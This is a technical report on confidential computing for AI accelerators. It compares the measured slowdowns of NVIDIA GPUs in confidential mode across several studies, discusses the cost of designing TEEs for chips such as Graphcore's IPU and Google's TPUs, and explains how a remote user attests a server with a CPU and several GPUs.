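Each test ran twice on a server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel Xeon processors, once in a TDX confidential virtual machine with the GPUs in confidential mode and once in an ordinary virtual machine with the GPUs in ordinary mode. The disks, models and settings stayed the same. Because both protections were turned on together, the results include the slowdown from protecting the CPU as well as the GPUs.

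| Work | GPUs | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Serving, patched software | 1 | About 1% |
| Serving, patched software | 4 | 1.5% |
| Serving, patched software | 8 | 2.8% to 3.6% |
| Serving, standard software | 1 | 34% to 39% |
| Training, two main tests | 8 | 10% to 12% |
| Training with 8-bit numbers | 8 | 19% |

Asad and Grunseid report that protection slows training by 10% to 13%. That range is partly based on the increase in time per step rather than the drop in throughput, and it excludes the 8-bit run.

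The four-GPU and eight-GPU serving tests used MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its weights for each token. The researchers repeated these tests five times in each mode and ran the eight-GPU test in two separate sessions. Single runs of the same eight-GPU test gave speed losses of 1.1% and 4.8%, so small differences between their other results mean little. An early run of another job showed a 16% loss when the actual loss was 2%, because previous work had left the GPU in a bad state. After that, they restarted the machine between runs.

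### What each command costs

The CPU directs a GPU by sending it commands, most of which start one small program, such as a matrix multiplication. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds (µs) per command without protection and 15.7 µs with it. The extra 12.25 µs adds up because generating one token can take hundreds of commands.

They tested a model with nine billion weights on one B200, using vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models. The server handled eight requests at a time, so each step produced eight tokens. A step took 4.51 milliseconds (ms) without protection and needed about 185 commands:

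185 × 12.25 µs ≈ 2.27 ms

4.51 ms + 2.27 ms = 6.78 ms

Eight tokens every 4.51 ms is about 1,774 tokens per second, and eight every 6.78 ms is about 1,180, which is 33% slower. The measured speeds were 1,772 and 1,179 tokens per second.

The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Asad and Grunseid got the figure of 185 by dividing the measured delay by the delay per command. They say vLLM splits each step into that many pieces, but they don't give a separate count. In a simple test program that sent about 181 commands per step, protection added 3.7 ms, while multiplying 181 by 12 µs predicts only 2.2 ms. They advise treating 12 µs as a minimum, and they measured about 31 µs when all eight GPUs belonged to one confidential virtual machine.

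Because the delay per command is fixed, the percentage lost depends on how long a step takes without protection. The other rows below apply the same 2.27 ms delay to hypothetical steps:

| Case | Step without protection | Step with protection | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU twice as fast | 2.26 ms | 4.53 ms | 50% |
| Measured example | 4.51 ms | 6.78 ms | 33% |
| Three times as much work per step | 13.53 ms | 15.80 ms | 14% |

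Protection slows a busy server less than a quiet one, because the busy server handles more requests in each step. It slows a faster GPU more, unless that GPU also gets more work.

Software can avoid most of the delay by sending fewer commands. CUDA can record a sequence of commands once, as a CUDA graph, and replay it with a single command. When Asad and Grunseid recorded the whole step in their test program, the protected time fell from 6.36 ms to 2.59 ms, 4% longer than the unprotected time. vLLM was already using graphs in the example above, but it recorded each step in pieces, with a break at every attention layer (where the model relates a token to earlier ones), which left about 185 commands. With graphs turned off, protection reduced vLLM's throughput by 48%.

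Researchers disagree about why commands take longer. Asad and Grunseid blame the encrypted channel to the GPU's system processor, although encryption itself used only 0.5% of the CPU's time. Yang, Sonji and Jog (2025), in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, traced commands on an H100 and found that launching a program took 1.42 times as long on average. They attribute this mostly to TDX, which has to pass control out of the confidential virtual machine when the driver sets up shared memory. If they are right, the CPU's protection causes part of the slowdown that seems to come from the GPU's.

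### A wait after every token

The 34% to 39% loss on standard software has another cause. After each step, the GPU sends the new tokens back to the CPU. Serving programs normally prepare the next step during this copy. In confidential mode, the copy goes through the staging buffer, and the program has to wait for it to finish before preparing the next step, which leaves the GPU idle.

Asad and Grunseid measured this with Qwen3-8B, a small model, on the standard version of SGLang. With 64 requests at a time, protection reduced throughput from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second. They fixed the slowdown by moving the copy to a separate thread, so the main program can continue while that thread waits. This cut the time per token from 8.68 ms to 5.63 ms, about the same as without protection. On a larger model, the patched software lost less than 1% at every load they tried. Across ten combinations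 of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

Their claim that protection does not increase energy use, because an idle GPU draws less power, is true only of the patched software. With the standard version, power fell from 687 to 543 watts, but throughput fell by a larger percentage, so each token took about 29% more energy.

Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found the same problem in vLLM on a B300, a faster Blackwell GPU. They work for Phala, the confidential inference company. Their simplest fix is a setting that stops vLLM from trying to overlap the copy with other work:

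| vLLM setting | Without protection | With protection | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap on (default) | 4,522 tokens/s | 3,550 tokens/s | 21% |
| Overlap off | 4,153 tokens/s | 4,104 tokens/s | 1% |

The 1% figure understates the loss, because turning overlap off also slows the unprotected server. Compared with the fastest unprotected setting, the protected server still loses 9%. Yin and Wang then wrote a patch of about 30 lines that moves the wait to another thread. Their figures show that the patch brought the server to 92% of its unprotected speed and recovered about half of the speed lost to protection, although they describe it as closing up to 92% of the gap. They lost access to the hardware before they could repeat that test.

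### Slower exchanges between GPUs

When a model runs on several GPUs, protection also slows the data they exchange, which Blackwell encrypts on NVLink. On four B200s, Asad and Grunseid measured an all-reduce at 156 GB per second with protection and 185 without it, a loss of 16%. An all-to-all, in which every GPU sends different data to each of the others, fell from 149 to 130 GB per second, or 13%. They report a 10% loss for both, which doesn't match their measurements. Short messages slowed more, with a small write to another GPU taking 14.5 µs instead of 3.7 µs.

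The effect on a service depends on how much of its time goes into these exchanges. A model processes the whole prompt at once and then generates the answer one token at a time. Under tensor parallelism, a prompt of 1,024 tokens means that the GPUs must combine results for all 1,024 tokens in every layer before they can continue. Generating an answer involves much smaller exchanges, and reading weights from memory takes up most of the time anyway. A long answer therefore spreads the cost of the prompt over more tokens. On eight GPUs, with 1,024-token prompts and one run per setting, the losses were:

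| Length of answer | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 14.4% |
| 512 tokens | 10.1% |
| 1,024 tokens | 7.0% |
| 2,048 tokens | 1.1% (about 3% in repeated tests) |

An operator can also reduce the exchanges by splitting the model across fewer GPUs. Under protection, MiniMax-M2.7 produced 2,420 tokens per second on four GPUs and about 2,500 on eight, so the extra four added little. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found a similar pattern with a larger model, Kimi K2.6, on B300s. With a single request, the model kept 59% of its normal speed when split across four GPUs and 46% across eight. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which sells confidential inference.

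Their measurements also cast doubt on encryption as the main cause. Confidential mode added 9 to 13 µs to each small exchange between Hopper GPUs, which do not encrypt NVLink, and 10 to 15 µs on Blackwell, which does. Large transfers lost 6% of their bandwidth on Hopper and 11% on Blackwell. Encryption might therefore explain about half of the lost bandwidth but little of the added delay. Verma and Drean suspect that NVIDIA's firmware does extra work to set up each exchange, but they can't confirm this because the firmware is closed.

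Blackwell's encryption hardware probably prevents much larger slowdowns. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (January 2025) reports that training steps on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average when the GPUs had to encrypt and check every message. For the language model GPT-2-XL, they took 41.6 times as long, and grouping data into fewer, larger messages reduced that factor to 3.03. The study predates NVIDIA's support for encrypted NVLink, so its results are not measurements of a current product, but they give an idea of the slowdown NVIDIA avoided by building encryption engines into the chip.

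### Why published figures differ so much

Other researchers have reported speed losses ranging from almost nothing to more than half. Among the earliest results, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) reported almost no overhead for a model with 70 billion weights on an H100. A model with 14 billion weights took 18% longer to produce its first token and 5% longer for each later one. This fits the fixed delays described above, because larger models spend longer calculating, so the same delay is a smaller share of the total time.

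In the one study that compares GPUs and CPUs directly, *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), protection slowed the GPU no more than the CPU. On H100s rented from Microsoft Azure, it slowed a model with seven billion weights by 4.4% to 7.5%. On Intel CPUs, TDX slowed language models running entirely on the CPU by about 5% to 10%.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), of the Mozilla company Anonym, found larger losses on Google Cloud in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. The paper was published in July 2026 but tested the older H100. Throughput fell by 15.0% for a model with seven billion weights and by 17.5% for one with 30 billion, measured against unprotected speed as in the other studies here. The paper reports these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the same differences by the lower, protected speed.

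The same issue probably affects the figures from Schambach and colleagues, who report overheads of 35% to 63% for a small model with short prompts on an H200. Where the overhead was 35%, the delay between tokens also rose by 35%, which suggests that they divided the lost speed by the protected speed. If so, the model lost 26% to 39% of its original throughput.

NVIDIA reports some of the smallest slowdowns. In *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, it advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance for a large Qwen model on B300 GPUs. The table lists 14 tests with losses from 1.0% to 7.5%, averaging 3.9%, so 96% would be a fairer summary. NVIDIA ran the tests on a version of SGLang that it had patched for confidential mode.

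| Study | GPU | Serving software or workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 | Patched SGLang | 1% to 8% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | vLLM, five workloads | 1% to 28% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | Unpatched vLLM | 30% to 57% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | vLLM | 4% to 8% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | H100 | Steady stream of requests | 15% to 17% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | Small model, short prompts | 26% to 39% |

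Software explains more of this spread than hardware does. On a B300, Verma and Drean measured about 1% extra delay per token with software that NVIDIA had adapted for confidential mode, and about 30% or more with unpatched vLLM. The workload also matters. In Yin and Wang's tests, the 1% loss came from a server that received requests at a limited rate, which left it time to absorb the delays, while the 28% loss came from a mixture-of-experts model running at full load.

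Protection also slows newer GPU generations by a larger percentage. Yin and Wang found that the same vLLM workload lost about 10% of its speed on an RTX PRO 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300, because the fixed delays had not shrunk along with the calculation time. Some techniques for speeding up a model increase the overhead. Speculative decoding, in which the server guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together, needs extra communication between the CPU and GPU. Verma and Drean found that it roughly tripled the overhead on a single Blackwell GPU, to about 70%.

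Results for training vary for similar reasons. Verma and Drean measured speed losses of 18% and 21% when training all of a model's weights on eight GPUs, well above Asad and Grunseid's main results. With LoRA, a cheaper method that trains only a small set of added weights, the losses were 30% and 32%. LoRA involves less calculation per step but nearly as much coordination. In a 2025 study of image-recognition models on an H100, Yang and colleagues found an average loss of 24% when processing 64 images at a time and 7.3% with 1,024. A protected training run will probably lose between 10% and 30% of its speed, so it is probably worth testing the actual job before buying GPUs.

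### Costs outside the main tests

Copying data to the GPU is much slower under protection, but the serving tests mostly leave this out because the weights are already loaded. Yin and Wang measured a drop from 55 to 11 GB per second on a B300. Loading a 59 GB model took 287 seconds with vLLM's default method. They cut this to 8.4 seconds by preparing several encrypted connections in advance and using them in parallel. Some of the improvement had little to do with protection, since using eight threads alone cut the time to 57 seconds. They did not publish an unprotected loading time.

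Slow copying can also delay responses from a running service. To save GPU memory, a server may move the KV cache of a paused conversation to the CPU and bring it back later. In Yin and Wang's test, this raised the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 ms. Turning off vLLM's overlap setting cut the wait to 413 ms.

Asad and Grunseid did not measure start-up or attestation. Schambach and colleagues found that attesting an Intel CPU and an H200 together took 1.16 seconds. Their verifier ran on the same machine and skipped some checks, so attestation would probably take longer in a real service. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up. If so, it would not slow individual requests.

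Traffic between servers may be the most important gap for very large models. Chrapek and colleagues report that protected cloud GPUs can exchange data between servers at no more than 3 GB per second, compared with 40 GB per second without protection. None of these studies ran a model or a training job across several protected servers, so the effect on a complete system is unknown.

### Engineering work and lost tools

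The smallest slowdowns all depend on engineers who know what to change. Most CUDA programs run unchanged in confidential mode, but Verma and Drean point out that making them run fast takes work on each application. Some of the usual advice is also wrong in this mode. For example, developers normally use pinned memory to speed up copies to the GPU, but ordinary memory was faster on a B300 with protection on. Protection cut copy speeds from 55.7 GB per second to between 4 and 11 with pinned memory, and from 19.2 to 15.0 with ordinary memory.

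Finding these problems takes longer than fixing them. Yin and Wang tried five other patches to vLLM before concluding that the scheduling setting was the cause. Asad and Grunseid had to work around the lost timing and multicast functions, move the token copy to another thread, and stop requesting pinned memory. NVIDIA, Confidential.ai, Phala and Tinfoil have all worked on patches for much the same delays, but none of them says how many hours it took. Each customer should have less of this work to do as the developers of SGLang and vLLM adopt the changes, but as of June 2026 the thread fix was not yet standard in either program.

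Confidential mode also makes slowdowns harder to diagnose. NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Systems, still runs but stops recording GPU activity, because a detailed record could expose protected data. Asad and Grunseid had to use a debugging mode to time individual commands, which slowed the GPU further. Yang and colleagues used NVIDIA's developer mode to access the performance counters. A company with a slow production server therefore has to reproduce the problem on a machine with weaker protection, using data it can risk exposing.

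## Does every new AI chip have to pay for its security again?

A chip's maker pays to design a TEE before it sells any chips, while customers bear the cost of running it. In April 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, by Miles Brundage and dozens of colleagues, argued that adding TEEs to specialised AI chips would take "renewed investment for every new design". This would be expensive if a company replaced its chips often and made few of each.

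The argument was mainly about specialised chips like Google's TPU, while GPUs counted as commodity hardware along with CPUs. It included two further reasons why specialised chips might cost more to protect. First, an unusual chip layout might need a new kind of protection, because a conventional TEE might not suit it. Second, many AI chip makers were small companies without the economies of scale of Intel or NVIDIA.

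### Spreading a fixed cost

The basic calculation is:

design cost per chip = fixed cost / chips made

Suppose, using invented figures, that a TEE costs $50 million to design and test. That adds $25 to the cost of each chip if the maker produces 2 million, and $2,500 if it produces 20,000.

Short generations make this worse only if the maker has to start again each time. Suppose a company makes 20,000 chips a year for four years:

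| What the company does | Total design cost | Cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Designs a new TEE every year | $200 million | $2,500 |
| Reuses most of the first TEE, spending $10 million on each later version | $80 million | $1,000 |
| Sells the same chip for all four years | $50 million | $625 |

The formula leaves out the cost of manufacturing the extra circuits, which recurs with every chip made. Design costs are not public, but published designs show which parts a company had to invent for a particular chip and which it could take from elsewhere.

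### A TEE that covers a whole chip

The best-documented TEE for a specialised AI chip is IPU Trusted Extensions (ITX), which Microsoft and the British start-up Graphcore built for Graphcore's Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU). *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes the IPU with ITX as the first AI accelerator to support confidential computing. The project's development board dates from May 2020, one month after the argument about renewed investment appeared.

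An IPU contains 1,472 small processors called tiles. Each tile has its own memory on the chip, for a total of about 900 MB. Before a program runs, the compiler decides what every tile will do and when it will send or receive data. With a GPU, by contrast, the driver on the host keeps sending commands while a program runs.

This layout makes the IPU easier to protect. The tiles' memory is on the chip, so ITX does not have to encrypt it. Each customer gets a whole IPU, so no other customer's program can run on it at the same time and spy through side channels. The compiled program contains the full schedule, so the customer does not have to trust the host's driver to direct the work. As a result, ITX can protect a training job without a CPU TEE, which NVIDIA's confidential mode requires.

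Suppose a company wants to train a model on scans from two hospitals. The company compiles the training program on its own computer and encrypts it. Each hospital encrypts its scans with its own key. All three upload their files to a rented server they do not trust.

To start a TEE, the server sends a request to the Confidential Compute Unit (CCU), a security chip on the IPU's board. The CCU waits for any data transfers to finish and switches the IPU into trusted mode, which blocks the host from the IPU's memory and configuration registers. It then wipes the tiles and measures the registers. The IPU can leave trusted mode only through a reset that erases its keys and memory.

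The CCU signs an attestation report that covers the IPU's configuration, the job and the identities of the participants. The company and the hospitals check the report and send the CCU their keys in encrypted form. They can then go offline. The CCU passes the keys to encryption engines on the IPU, the tiles load the program, and training begins. When training ends, the IPU encrypts the trained model so that only the recipients named in the job can read it.

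The CCU is an off-the-shelf microcontroller from STMicroelectronics running firmware the researchers wrote. When it first starts, it generates a secret that never leaves it, so even the manufacturer has no copy. It derives its other keys using a variant of DICE, an industry standard for giving devices an identity. The design also includes a scheme for certifying updated firmware.

### Feeding encrypted data to the tiles

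Four encryption engines sit between the PCIe connection and the tiles. The data arrives in frames of up to 1,024 bytes. Each frame starts with a 16-byte number that identifies it and ends with a 16-byte authentication tag, leaving up to 992 bytes for data. The number and tag take up about 3% of the largest frame and would take up 25% of the smallest possible frame, which is 128 bytes.

An engine uses the tag to check that nobody has altered the frame, and the tile checks that it received the frame it requested. Suppose a tile requests frame 6 of a hospital's scans and the host sends frame 5 again. The tag on frame 5 is valid, so the engine decrypts it. But its number isn't 6, so the tile raises a security exception, and the CCU can end the job.

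NVIDIA's copy engines prevent replays by keeping their own counters, so blocks must arrive in order. ITX puts a number in each frame so that many tiles can fetch different parts of the data at once. This keeps the hardware simpler but leaves more work to Graphcore's compiler, which must never use the same number twice with one key. It also has to schedule the tiles so that each of an engine's 16 key slots handles only one frame at a time.

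### What the prototype showed

The ITX circuits took up less than 1% of the chip, and Graphcore did not have to change the tiles' processors or memory. The extra manufacturing cost per chip was probably small, so most of the cost would have come from engineering.

Vaswani and colleagues trained three versions of ResNet, an image-recognition network, on one IPU. Dividing the number of images processed by the speeds they published gives these running times:

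| Model | Without protection | With protection | Extra time | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 58 s | 92 s | 34 s | 37% |
| ResNet-56 | 181 s | 207 s | 26 s | 13% |
| ResNet-110 | 1,089 s | 1,123 s | 34 s | 3% |

The extra time was roughly the same in all three tests, even though the longest took almost 20 times as long as the shortest. That fits the paper's finding that 96% of the overhead came from starting and ending the TEE and only 4% from encrypting data during training. An extra half-minute would hardly matter in a training run that takes days, but the "less than 5%" figure in the paper's summary applies only to the largest model tested.

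These tests also put very little load on the encryption engines. Each image was 32 by 32 pixels, or about 3 KB if each pixel takes three bytes, so even the fastest test needed less than 100 MB of images per second. The engines can handle 32 GB per second. A job that constantly moves large amounts of data might slow down more.

The board had two IPUs, but the researchers' software supported only one. Neither the links between the IPUs nor the wires connecting them to the CCU were encrypted, so someone with physical access could have attacked either. Vaswani and colleagues say a future IPU could fix both weaknesses by moving the root of trust onto the chip and adding encryption engines to the links. Both changes would have added to the cost of designing the next generation.

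The software was also incomplete, as it did not measure the program after decrypting it and could not securely resume an interrupted job. An earlier version of the paper, *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022), reported that the security circuits behaved as specified but left attempts to defeat them for future work. The prototype is good evidence that a small addition to a chip can support a TEE, but much weaker evidence that this TEE would have withstood an attack.

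ITX also suits training better than a public chatbot. If a model has a few regular users, each can have a separate key. With a large and changing group of users, a trusted server would have to decrypt their requests and re-encrypt them with a smaller set of keys. Vaswani and colleagues suggest running that server in a CPU TEE, which would bring back some of the dependence on CPU security that ITX avoids for training.

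### What happened to Graphcore

Graphcore lost $205 million on revenue of $2.7 million in 2022, according to Peddie's *Graphcore's IPU doing well at SoftBank*. The Japanese investment company SoftBank bought it in July 2024 for an estimated $500 million to $600 million. ITPro's *Beleaguered AI chip firm Graphcore acquired by SoftBank* reports that investors had valued Graphcore at $2.5 billion in 2020.

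Peddie blames Graphcore's problems on the cost of switching away from NVIDIA's CUDA software and does not fault the IPU's design. ITX therefore did not cause those problems, but it is hard to see how the company could have paid to finish it. Even a hypothetical $5 million for the remaining work would have been almost twice its 2022 revenue. Graphcore also had a lot of help with the prototype from Microsoft, which employed eight of the twelve researchers on the 2022 paper, including Vaswani and Volos, who had earlier designed the GPU TEE Graviton.

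In 2023, Vaswani and colleagues still described ITX as experimental and said turning it into a product would take significant work. Peddie reports that Graphcore and its sister company Ampere are now developing Izanagi, a chip that combines the IPU's design with Ampere's CPU technology. His account does not mention ITX.

### Neural processors with outside memory

ITX could leave memory unencrypted because everything the tiles were working on fit inside the chip. Many neural processing units (NPUs) keep weights in separate memory chips, where an attacker could read or replace them. A designer could detect replays there with a tree of counters, as the original SGX did, but the tree would take up space and slow memory access.

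TNPU, a 2022 design from researchers at KAIST in South Korea, avoids the tree by exploiting how neural networks use memory. An NPU usually reads and writes data in large blocks, in an order known in advance. Trusted software can therefore keep one version number for a whole block instead of a counter for every 64 bytes. The version number is used to compute the authentication codes, so old data fails the check against a newer version number.

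GuardNN, another design from 2022, aims to remove the CPU from the trusted computing base by adding instructions that let a remote user set up an encrypted connection directly with the accelerator. But Vaswani and colleagues point out that the CPU still controls the order of the instructions, so an attacker who controls the CPU could change the computation. ITX avoids this problem because the IPU's compiled program includes the schedule.

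A maker could not simply copy any of these designs onto a different chip. ITX relies on large on-chip memory and a fixed schedule, while TNPU relies on large, predictable blocks. Such features can make specialised chips easier to protect than GPUs, but engineers have to work out a suitable design for each layout. This supports the 2020 claim that some layouts would need new security features.

### Companies that build chips for their own servers

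Google, Apple and Amazon design AI chips for use in their own data centres, so they can protect users' data by restricting the whole server, without necessarily building a TEE into the accelerator.

Google uses TPUs in Private AI Compute, a service that runs AI models for its Pixel phones. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that a phone connects to a server protected by AMD's CPU TEE, and that server passes the request to TPU servers over encrypted connections. Google calls the TPU servers a "hardened TPU platform" and describes their protection as "comparable to a typical TEE".

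Google extended its existing server security system, Titanium, to TPUs starting with the sixth generation, called Trillium. Titanium relies on Titan, a security chip that Google already used as the root of trust in its servers. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Google also disabled shell access on the TPU servers, so administrators cannot log in and run commands. Google mentions memory encryption and checks on devices' memory access for the overall service, but it does not say whether the TPU encrypts its own memory. The public description therefore fits a locked-down server whose software Google can attest, but it does not establish that the TPU itself contains a TEE.

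Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the service, and Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) describe the 100 person-days of work in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*. They considered the TPU platform as part of the overall architecture but reviewed other components in more detail, such as the front-end server and the encrypted connections. They concluded that a rogue employee should not be able to obtain users' data but that Google as an organisation could.

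Anderson and colleagues consider this unavoidable because whoever designs the hardware could add a hidden way to extract data. NVIDIA could do so too, but a customer who rents an NVIDIA GPU is usually trying to keep data from a separate cloud company. With Private AI Compute, the same company designs the chip and owns the server, so the service does not meet the usual standard for a TEE, which treats the server's owner as a possible attacker.

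Google Cloud relies on NVIDIA for the confidential accelerators it offers to outside customers. A June 2026 summary of its confidential products in *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) lists the RTX PRO 6000 and Hopper GPUs but no TPUs.

Apple launched its own service, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 using only Apple chips. These chips combine a CPU and a GPU, so the two do not communicate over an exposed PCIe link as they do in an NVIDIA server. Apple also allows no privileged access while the service is running and publishes the software so that outside researchers can inspect it. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* gives little detail about the protections in the chips themselves.

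In June 2026, Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, where it uses Intel's TDX, Google's Titan chip and NVIDIA GPUs. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) identifies the GPUs as Blackwells, and NVIDIA confirms this. The service does not appear to use TPUs, even though Google hosts it and helped develop the AI models.

Neither company has explained this choice. One possible reason is that Apple requires attestation of components that could leak user data to depend on at least two roots of trust from independent suppliers. Google makes both the TPU and the Titan chip, so the two together would not meet that requirement. Chip supply or the software Apple wanted to use could also have influenced the choice.

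Using NVIDIA's chips saved Apple the cost of developing another accelerator TEE, but Apple still had to do a lot of work around the GPU. Apple and Google wrote an open-source version of the host software, and Apple keeps a public-style, append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. Apple is also keeping its own servers. InfoQ (2026) describes the arrangement as an expansion and says the two systems will run in parallel.

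Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips run in servers built on Nitro, AWS's own virtualisation and security hardware. AWS says its staff cannot log in to a Nitro server and read a customer's data. As with Google's service, this protection comes from the server around the accelerator.

Companies that own both the chips and the servers have a cheaper option than the 2020 argument assumed. They can develop a security chip and server software once and use them with many processors, but users then have to place more trust in the company running the service. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* did anticipate that accelerators might need something other than a conventional TEE.

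### High prices and larger batches

NVIDIA sells enough data-centre GPUs to spread the design cost over many chips, which shows that an accelerator can sell in large enough numbers to justify a TEE. This is consistent with the 2020 argument, which treated NVIDIA as one of the large companies with an advantage.

An accelerator's high price also means that its TEE can cost much more per chip than a CPU's without taking a larger share of the price. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company spends $50 million designing a TEE for a $30,000 accelerator and sells 200,000 of them. The TEE costs $250 per chip, or about 0.8% of the price. A company that spent the same amount on a TEE for a $1,000 CPU would have to sell 6 million chips to reach the same percentage.

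Even chips that a company makes only for itself may be produced in large numbers. SiliconANGLE reports that one cluster of Google's Ironwood TPUs can contain 9,216 chips, so 20,000 chips would fill little more than two clusters of that size.

### Parts that a new chip can reuse

Chip makers now also have more shared technology, including the SPDM, IDE and TDISP standards for connecting a device securely to a CPU. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledge that TDISP is more efficient than ITX's own method because the CPU encrypts data in hardware. Makers that follow these standards can also use the support AMD and Intel are building into their processors. But TDISP works only with confidential virtual machines, so the customer has to trust an operating system and drivers that ITX could leave out.

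Open designs can provide the root of trust. OpenTitan, which Google and several partners announced in 2019, is an open-source design for a security chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA later developed Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that a company can build into a CPU, GPU or other accelerator. Caliptra handles the chip's identity, firmware measurement and attestation, so a small company can use it instead of designing those functions itself.

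But a root of trust cannot stop the host from reading an accelerator's memory. ITX is a useful example of how much would remain to be done:

| Part of ITX | Could another chip maker reuse it? |
|---|---|
| Root of trust | Mostly, since it uses an off-the-shelf microcontroller and a standard way to derive keys |
| Encryption circuits | Mostly, since they use the standard AES-GCM cipher |
| Choosing the key for each piece of data | Only with changes, since the method depends on how the IPU connects its tiles |
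| Blocking access by the host | Only with changes, since the engineers must find every route into the new chip |
| Compiler and loading software | Very little, since both are specific to the IPU |

Shared parts therefore lower the cost of attestation and encryption more than the cost of isolation. The maker also has to test how the parts work together, because a debugging port or a forgotten data path can let the host bypass even a correct encryption engine.

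### Yearly generations and small makers

Google announced Ironwood in April 2025 (SiliconANGLE) and the eighth generation of TPUs a year later (Google, 2026). The new generation has two chips, one of them designed specifically for training. Much of the Titanium system probably carries over to them, since Google says it has covered TPUs from the sixth generation onwards. If each chip needed a separate TEE instead, Google would have to pay for two designs in one year and spread the cost of each over only part of its TPU production.

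NVIDIA has also had to keep investing since Hopper, in encryption for NVLink, in memory encryption for the RTX PRO 6000 and in protection for a whole Vera Rubin rack. Its newer GPUs build on the methods it developed for Hopper, but each change in how the chips connected or stored data created new security work.

So the 2020 argument was right that new designs need renewed investment, but the full cost does not recur each time. A large company can reuse its root of trust, firmware and testing methods, and pay for what has changed. A start-up making its first chip has no earlier TEE to build on. It can adopt Caliptra and the PCIe standards, but must still pay for the chip-specific work before it knows how many chips it will sell.

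## How does a remote user check a machine with a CPU and several GPUs?

Suppose a company wants to run its model on a rented server with an Intel CPU and eight NVIDIA GPUs. Before releasing the key that decrypts the model's weights, the company needs evidence that its virtual machine runs the right software and that all eight GPUs are genuine, in confidential mode and running approved firmware.

### One complete check

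The description of the CPU's part of the check follows the sequence in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), which reports tests of TDX and H100s on Google Cloud by the security company CENSUS. The description of the GPU's part comes from Gu and colleagues' study of the H100.

1. The company's verifier sends the virtual machine a fresh random number.
2. Software in the virtual machine requests a report from the CPU's TDX module. The report contains six measurements: one of the module itself, one of the virtual machine's initial contents and four that record later stages of startup. It also has a 64-byte field that the virtual machine can fill, in this case with a hash of the random number and a new public key. An Intel enclave outside the virtual machine signs the report.
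3. The same software uses NVIDIA's driver to request a report from each GPU, passing on the random number. Each GPU signs its report with an attestation key, which it derives at startup from its factory secret and measurements of its firmware.
4. The verifier follows the CPU's certificates to Intel's root certificate and checks the signature. It then compares the six measurements and the 64-byte field with the values it expects.
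5. For each GPU, the verifier follows five certificates, which belong to the attestation key, the individual GPU, NVIDIA's provisioning authority, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root. The driver supplies the last three, so the verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy. Otherwise, a compromised driver could supply a false root and a chain to match.
6. The verifier asks NVIDIA's revocation service whether NVIDIA has withdrawn any of these certificates.
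7. The verifier checks the signature and random number on the GPU's report and reads the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's startup firmware. It downloads a signed file of reference values for each version and checks the signatures on those files too.
8. The verifier compares up to 64 measurement records with the reference values. Each record contains a hash of a piece of firmware or a configuration. If one doesn't match, the GPU fails.
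9. If the CPU and all eight GPUs pass, the company encrypts the decryption key with the public key from step 2, so that only the virtual machine can read it, and sends it. The virtual machine switches the GPUs to a "ready" state, and they can start work.

Companies can get much of this software ready-made. NVIDIA describes a setup that uses Trustee, an open-source program that checks attestation and releases keys. Intel (2026) offers Trust Authority, an online service that checks a CPU and up to eight GPUs in one request and returns a signed result.

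### Proving that the chips belong together

Nine valid reports do not prove that the nine chips are in the same machine. The random number proves only that each report is new. Suppose the server's owner gives the virtual machine a GPU with confidential mode turned off and keeps a protected GPU in another server. The owner forwards the random number to the protected GPU and submits its report. The report passes every check, but the weights go to the unprotected GPU.

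To prevent this substitution, the software inside the virtual machine must accept reports only from GPUs with which it has set up an encrypted connection. The CPU's report includes measurements of this software, so the verifier can detect whether the owner has replaced it with a more permissive version. This is why Intel says that checking the GPU alone does not provide a complete confidential computing solution.

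The software can also tie the reports together by collecting the GPU reports first, hashing them and including the hash in the CPU report's 64-byte field. If the owner then swapped a GPU report, the hash of the GPU reports would no longer match the one in the CPU report.

Meta uses a different arrangement for Private Processing, which runs AI models on WhatsApp messages using AMD CPUs and NVIDIA H100s. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, revised October 2026), the virtual machine checks its own GPU during startup and shuts down if the check fails. The user's phone checks only the CPU's report, which covers the software that checked the GPU. This gives the phone less work, but the user depends entirely on that software to check the GPU correctly.

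Employees of Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA are drafting a common format for combined results. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "all-or-nothing" rule: a company releases secrets only if the verifier has established that every component is trusted and tied to the others. One field in the result records whether the verifier has established this, as "true", "false" or "unknown". The field is optional, so a careful company should treat a missing value as a failure.

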